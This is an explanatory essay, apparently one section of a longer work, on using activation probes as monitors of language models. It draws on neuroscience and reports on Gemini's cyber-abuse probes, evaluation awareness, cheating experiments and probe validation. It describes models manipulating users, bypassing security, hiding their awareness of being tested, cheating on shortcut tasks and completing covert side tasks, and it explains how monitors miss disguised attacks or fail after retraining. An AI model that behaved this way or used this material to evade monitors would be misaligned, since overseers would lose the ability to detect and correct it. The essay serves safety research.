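Probes and interventions can both give convincing results on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests.

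The paper's own experiments compare trained language models with copies whose connections are random. On 1,000 film reviews, probes could read sentiment from every layer of BERT, an older language model, with better than chance accuracy. But in no layer was the accuracy significantly higher than in 100 randomised copies. The test calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (number of copies + 1)

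With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. A random network can pass this kind of probe because it still receives the words of the review, and words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment. The probe's accuracy was therefore not good evidence that training had produced information about sentiment in BERT, though BERT may still contain that information.

Probes did better on other concepts. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies in BERT's middle layers. Probes for the location of named places beat them in Pythia-160m's final layers, even though much of that information was already present in the model's representation of the words. In both cases, the probes beat random networks by a smaller margin than they beat guessing, but the smaller margin is more meaningful.

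Interventions have the same problem. The paper cites work in which methods that search for causal mechanisms also produced plausible explanations of random networks. It attributes this partly to networks having several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. Suppose that units A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. As in the Shapley example, removing either unit alone changes nothing, so an explanation that uses only A fits as well as one that uses only B. Forcing either unit to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output. Only an explanation that includes both units predicts all of these results. In a large model, researchers rarely know in advance which interventions would separate the pathways.

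## What the neuroscience implies for probes used as monitors

A probe can accurately decode information that a model doesn't use, and some probes score well even on networks that have learned nothing. Developers have still started using probes to monitor deployed models. How much these problems matter depends on what a probe is for. A probe that checks what a user has asked for is much easier to validate than one meant to detect a state of the model, such as deception.

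### Probes on deployed models

Google DeepMind uses probes to catch people asking its model Gemini for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying research, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes are attractive mainly because of their low cost. Having a second language model read every conversation can double the expense, whereas a probe reuses activations the first model has already computed. The selected probe was nearly as accurate as a language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

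The probe scores every token in a prompt, so its designers have to decide how to combine the scores. A plain average works fairly well on short prompts. But if someone hides one malicious request in hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code, the average barely changes. The selected probe instead slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes a weighted average within each window and keeps the highest average.

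| Kind of prompt | Error | Linear probe, plain average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short everyday requests | Wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks hidden in long prompts | Missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
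| Attacks disguised as stories | Missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues checked that the model's replies to the disguised attacks were harmful. The model had therefore processed enough of each request to help with it, but the selected probe still missed more than two in five of these attacks. As with brain recordings, failing to decode information doesn't show that it is absent. The researchers got their lowest error by using the probe for the clear cases and sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the margins of error were wide.

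According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI added a similar tool with GPT-5.6: activation classifiers for cyber abuse. OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour by the model itself check the model's reasoning and actions. They run on all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools.

Anthropic's published accounts of reading internal states mostly concern training and checks before release. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report published in April 2026, Anthropic reported monitoring activations in transcripts from the model's training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that card, describes an automated system that flagged transcripts in which a feature was unusually active, at the 99th percentile. The flagged transcripts included cases of manipulation and bypassing security. One feature, labelled as guilt and shame over wrongdoing, became active as the model proposed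 emptying files instead of deleting them.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 discussed the analysis of model internals as part of the reliability of its alignment assessment. One reason in the card for wanting such analysis is that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor. As weak evidence for this, Anthropic cites that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected.

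### Reading the conversation and reading the model

A security expert can read a prompt and judge whether it asks for help with a cyberattack, so developers can measure the probe's errors directly. It doesn't matter whether Gemini uses the probe's direction to write its answer. Ritchie's group made a similar point about brain–machine interfaces, which can work even if the brain doesn't use the decoded information.

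Nobody can check in the same way whether a model is deceiving someone or has recognised a test. Researchers usually have to create examples, for instance by telling the model to lie or by writing prompts that resemble tests. A probe trained on these examples may detect the instruction or the style of the prompt instead of the intended state. Neuroscientists face the same problem when a decoder predicts an animal's choice only because it has detected the stimulus.

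Causal tests therefore matter more for a state probe, because they help connect the direction it reads with something the model does. These tests are still needed when a method produces readable output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewarded accurate reconstruction and did not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers were right to check these cases with other methods.

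### Prediction without causation

A monitor only has to predict misconduct, so some of the concern about causation is misplaced. Suppose the guilt feature in Mythos Preview slightly restrains the model, so that removing it would make misconduct more common. The feature would not be a cause of misconduct, but it would still be a good alarm if it were active mainly when the model was about to break a rule. Similarly, VIP neurons predicted monkeys' heading judgements better than MSTd neurons did, although silencing VIP made no significant difference to those judgements.

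A monitor that runs alongside a model needs a warning early enough to stop the model before it acts. The warning can come from any part of the model, so even a copy of a decision made elsewhere can be useful if it arrives in time.

A probe is useful as a monitor only while the signal it reads stays linked to the model's behaviour, and a change in the inputs can break that link. The linear probe with a plain average missed 14% of short attacks on Gemini but 99% of those in long prompts. Further training can also change what the model relies on. In the depth experiment, after monkeys learned a harder task, they no longer needed MT for one they already knew, although their MT neurons responded as before.

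MT had mattered to the monkeys' judgements before that training, so a causal signal can lose its influence too. A successful causal test is evidence about the model tested, and later versions may differ. Anthropic reported that the causal effects of individual features in Mythos Preview often changed during post-training.

A monitor can fail badly even when the probe inside it works well, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model performs 100,000 tasks and a certain internal state is present in 1,000 of them. The probe detects the state in 90% of those tasks and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others, so it flags 900 + 990 = 1,890 tasks. The model cheats in 900 tasks both before and after further training, but the cheating shifts from mostly tasks where the state is present to mostly tasks where it is absent.

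| | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating with the state present | 800 | 100 |
| Cheating with the state absent | 100 | 800 |
| Tasks flagged | 1,890 | 1,890 |
| Cheating that the probe flags | 721 | 98 |
| Share of cheating caught | 80% | 11% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 38% | 5% |

The calculation assumes that the probe reads the state equally well whether or not the model cheats. In general, if h is the probe's hit rate for the state, f is its false-alarm rate, and q is the share of cheating that happens when the state is present, then

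share of cheating caught = hq + f(1 − q)

Further training reduced q from 8/9 to 1/9 but did not change h or f. A developer who rechecked the probe against labelled examples of the state would find nothing wrong, and the number of alarms would stay the same. The failure appears only when someone compares the alarms with actual cheating, which is hard when cheating is rare or when the monitor is the main way of finding it.

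### Awareness of being tested

Safety tests are useful only if models behave in them roughly as they do in ordinary use. A model might behave better than usual when it recognises a test, so several laboratories now look for signs that it has done so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what probes could decode, what the models said and what steering changed in open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

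Heidari and colleagues built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one implied that the model was talking to a real user and the other to an evaluator. The probe was the mean difference between the model's activations for the two versions. They then used it to separate 100 real user requests from 100 questions in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. All six models had at least one layer in which the probe scored above 0.7 (chance is 0.5).

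That accuracy is moderate, and choosing the best of many layers slightly inflates it. The two sets of test prompts also differed in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues think these differences are unlikely to explain the result, because the 16 pairs held them constant, and a comparison with random directions supported this view. The matching helps, but a direction learned from matched prompts can still respond to topic or style when the test prompts differ in either.

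The models rarely mentioned being tested. GPT-5.4 graded 3,000 responses from each model to MASK questions, from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0, and no more than 0.2% scored 2 or 3.

The probe was also poor at predicting which responses would show awareness. This comparison resembles choice probability, because every prompt came from the same benchmark and the researchers looked for differences in the response. The strongest rank correlation in any model or layer was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B. In four of the six models, the probe's best correlation was lower than the best correlation from random directions.

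Heidari and colleagues conclude that the internal signal and the model's statements are only weakly related. The evidence is less clear than the small numbers suggest, because remarks this rare put a low ceiling on the correlation. If a fraction p of responses show awareness, even a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would reach a rank correlation of only about

√(3p(1 − p))

If each response counts separately, the maximum possible correlation is about 0.39 in Qwen3-32B, and the observed value was roughly half of that. In Nemotron3-49B, where only five of the 3,000 responses scored above 0, the maximum is about 0.07, so a low correlation in that model is almost no evidence about the probe.

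Steering had a clearer effect in some of the four steered models. Pushing activations towards the evaluation side raised the average grade by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effects were irregular, and some settings made the model return empty responses. The researchers tried pushes up to the size of the model's average activation, large enough to produce states that may never occur in normal use. Pushing the other way could reveal little, because the models hardly ever mentioned tests even without steering.

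Steering along the direction can therefore make some models talk about being tested. Whether it changes how they behave in a test matters more for safety. MASK includes a way of scoring honesty, but Heidari and colleagues used only its prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the steered models became more or less honest.

### A stable direction with a changing effect

Olmo3 is available from several stages of its training, so Heidari and colleagues could follow the same signal over time. The direction changed substantially during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after pretraining, and then hardly at all. The directions from supervised fine-tuning and later stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another.

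The effect of steering was less stable. In the 7-billion-parameter model, steering became more effective as training went on. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it was most effective before fine-tuning, weakened afterwards, and strengthened again after training on reasoning. The steady increase described in the paper's abstract occurred only in the smaller model.

Between fine-tuning and the final stage, the share of the larger model's responses that showed any awareness also rose from 3.4% to 6.1%. Someone monitoring this model would have been reading almost exactly the same direction throughout that rise. The effects in this model were small, so this is only modest evidence, but it fits what happened with MT when monkeys learned new tasks.

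Internal readings and statements also diverged in Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that Anthropic's tools found clear internal signs of test awareness in 6.8% of the model's turns during behavioural audits. The model mentioned a test in 1.1% of all turns, 0.3% with these signs and 0.8% without them. Relying on either measure alone would have missed most of the turns identified by the other, because the model did not mention a test in about 96% of the turns with internal signs, and the tools found no clear signs in almost three-quarters of the turns in which it did.

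### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A monitor for test awareness is useful mainly if that awareness affects what the model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real tasks. All six did worse in the tests, contrary to the usual worry that models will behave better when tested.

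Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference, whose direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. A probe that detects only "this is a test" may therefore be tracking the wrong variable, even if it does so accurately.

The effect also differs between versions of the same model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results from a quick experiment that gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 57% to 53% in Claude Fable 5.1, but from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2. Even if a probe detected test awareness equally well in both versions, its reading would probably predict cheating much better in the newer one.

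This result seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that mentioning a test changed little. But the added line also said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which strongly hints at its purpose. The two experiments also used different models and tasks.

In its more recent audits, Anthropic tries to include the link to behaviour in the measurement. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect test awareness to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour.

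The criticism is fair. A judge may find a plausible connection between an internal state and a choice, but this is still an interpretation of two things that occurred together. Estimating how much the awareness affects the choice would require running the same scenarios with the awareness increased or reduced and counting how often the choice changed.

### How much the activations add

A monitor that reads activations may still get most of its information from the conversation. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*, tested how much a monitor benefits from seeing the exact computations that produced a response.

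In the main task, four models read an anecdote and judged whether its author had behaved badly. The prompt also hinted at which answer the user favoured. The monitor had to tell whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The monitor was a copy of the same model with a small set of extra trained weights, which became active only after the original exchange had finished. It could therefore use everything the model had computed without affecting the answer.

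The researchers trained other monitors on altered versions of each exchange. They paraphrased the prompt, put the whole exchange into a single message, or added a system prompt. These edits kept the meaning and sometimes the exact wording, but changed the model's computation. All the monitors had to predict what had happened in the original run.

Monitors trained on the original computations scored 0.96 to 0.98. The best of the altered versions scored 0.95 to 0.97, and the original's advantage never exceeded 0.014. This shows that most of the monitors' success did not depend on the particular run that produced the behaviour. It does not measure how much activations add to text, because the altered versions still supplied activations from the same model.

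Some anecdotes and hints make a model likely to give in, and a monitor can learn to recognise them, much as a researcher can predict a trained monkey's choices from the stimulus. To test whether the monitor also detects something about the individual decision, researchers need cases where the content predicts that decision poorly. Oldfield and colleagues separately examined cases where paraphrasing the prompt changed whether the hint altered the model's answer. All the methods did worse on these, but the monitors with the original computations kept the highest average score in every model, often by a wider margin than before.

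A simpler method, which used only how strongly the model had preferred its answer to the alternative, scored 0.92 to 0.96 overall, but as much as 0.275 lower on the examples that were sensitive to paraphrasing. A developer who looked only at the overall score could have mistaken the method for an adequate monitor.

The original computations also helped monitors predict, before the model saw a hint, whether the hint would change its answer. The signal therefore did not come only from the model's reaction to the hint, but Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know its source. Their models chose between two answers without writing any reasoning, so the advantage could be larger or smaller in long tasks where a model has something to hide.

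### Which lessons carry over

Researchers can copy a language model, perturb it exactly and reset it, as they can with the smaller artificial networks but not with a brain. The monkeys gradually learned to compensate while LIP was silenced, but a language model cannot do this while its weights stay fixed.

Researchers can also save a model at every stage of training and try the same probe on each version, whereas they could not return the depth-trained monkeys to their earlier state. A finding about one copy of a model applies to every other copy with the same weights and settings, while two monkeys in the same experiment often differed. But anything a monitor misses in one copy, it will also miss in the others.

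Even when researchers control an ablation exactly, other parts of the model can compensate for it within the same run, as the backup attention heads did. An ablation that has no effect is therefore still only weak evidence that the ablated direction is unimportant.

The superior colliculus experiment, in which MT kept its attention signals while the monkeys failed to use the cue, has an especially direct counterpart in language models. Information about each token passes from earlier layers to later ones, so a probe on a middle layer cannot detect what later layers do with the signal it measures until the resulting text is fed back into the model. The probe's output could look normal even when a later layer does not use that signal.

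Training can also teach a model to escape activation monitors, a problem with no close parallel in these animal experiments.

### Proposed standards for validating probes

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter rules about what a probe or an intervention can establish. It sets out five principles, plus a "principle 0" about measurement that underlies them. It draws on several of the same experiments, including the silencing of song circuits in finches and of premotor cortex in mice. The table applies each principle to a probe for deception.

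| Principle | What to ask about a deception probe |
|---|---|
| 0. Conclusions depend on the method of measurement | Does the result hold for other layers, tokens and prompts? |
| 1. The unit of explanation is a hypothesis | Is a single direction enough, or does the model represent deception in several ways? |
| 2. A model may represent information without using it | Does removing or changing the information alter the model's answers? |
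| 3. Having an effect does not reveal a component's role | Does the direction lead the model to deceive, or does it register that deception has begun? |
| 4. Individual roles do not reveal how the parts work together | What supplies the signal, and what could replace it? |
| 5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, and revisit the original unit | Does the probe still work after further training? |

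The principles are a sensible guide to what each experiment leaves open. But the paper supports them with argument and examples, and doesn't test whether following them leads to better monitors. It sets no threshold for a sufficient effect and no rule for when to stop investigating. It also aims to explain mechanisms, which is more than a monitor needs. For an alarm, principles 0 and 5 probably matter most, because they concern whether its accuracy will hold when conditions change. Principles 3 and 4 are more useful for anticipating when it might fail.

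A narrower proposal is to add a necessity check to the usual validation of probes. Developers often show that a direction detects a behaviour and that steering along it changes the behaviour. A large enough push may do this even if the model doesn't normally use the direction. The check therefore removes the direction and measures whether the behaviour becomes less common. If **a** is the model's activation and **v** is the direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

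**a**′ = **a** − (**a** · **v**)**v**

Removing the probe's direction and checking whether the model's behavior changes is essentially amnesic probing applied to a monitor. It is a useful addition because it tests the model's ordinary use of the direction, but it can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the signal matters. Another part of the model may hold the same information, or the direction may be a good detector without being the right one to remove.

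The earlier example with two units, whose activities were s + n and n, shows how this can happen. The best decoder had weights (1, −1). Removing that direction from the activations leaves both units at s/2 + n, so each still carries half of the signal and the behaviour might continue. Removing the activity pattern (1, 0) instead would eliminate the signal. Researchers should therefore check what information remains after an edit before they conclude that the behaviour doesn't depend on the signal.

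Using the mean difference as the direction doesn't always solve this. If deceptive training examples are also much longer than honest ones, the mean difference might be 1 unit along a direction the model uses to deceive and 3 units along one that reflects length. Removing the combined direction would then remove only 10% of any independent variation along the deception direction. We might then wrongly conclude from the check that the model has no usable direction for deception, when the problem is the training examples.

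A probe that passes the check could still stop working later, because the next round of training could change what the model relies on. Failing the check is a good reason to doubt that steering along the probe's direction will control the behaviour, or that the probe explains it. For a probe used as an alarm, how well it predicts the behaviour on realistic inputs matters more, including in cases where the text alone is a poor guide. Developers need to measure this again after every update to the model.
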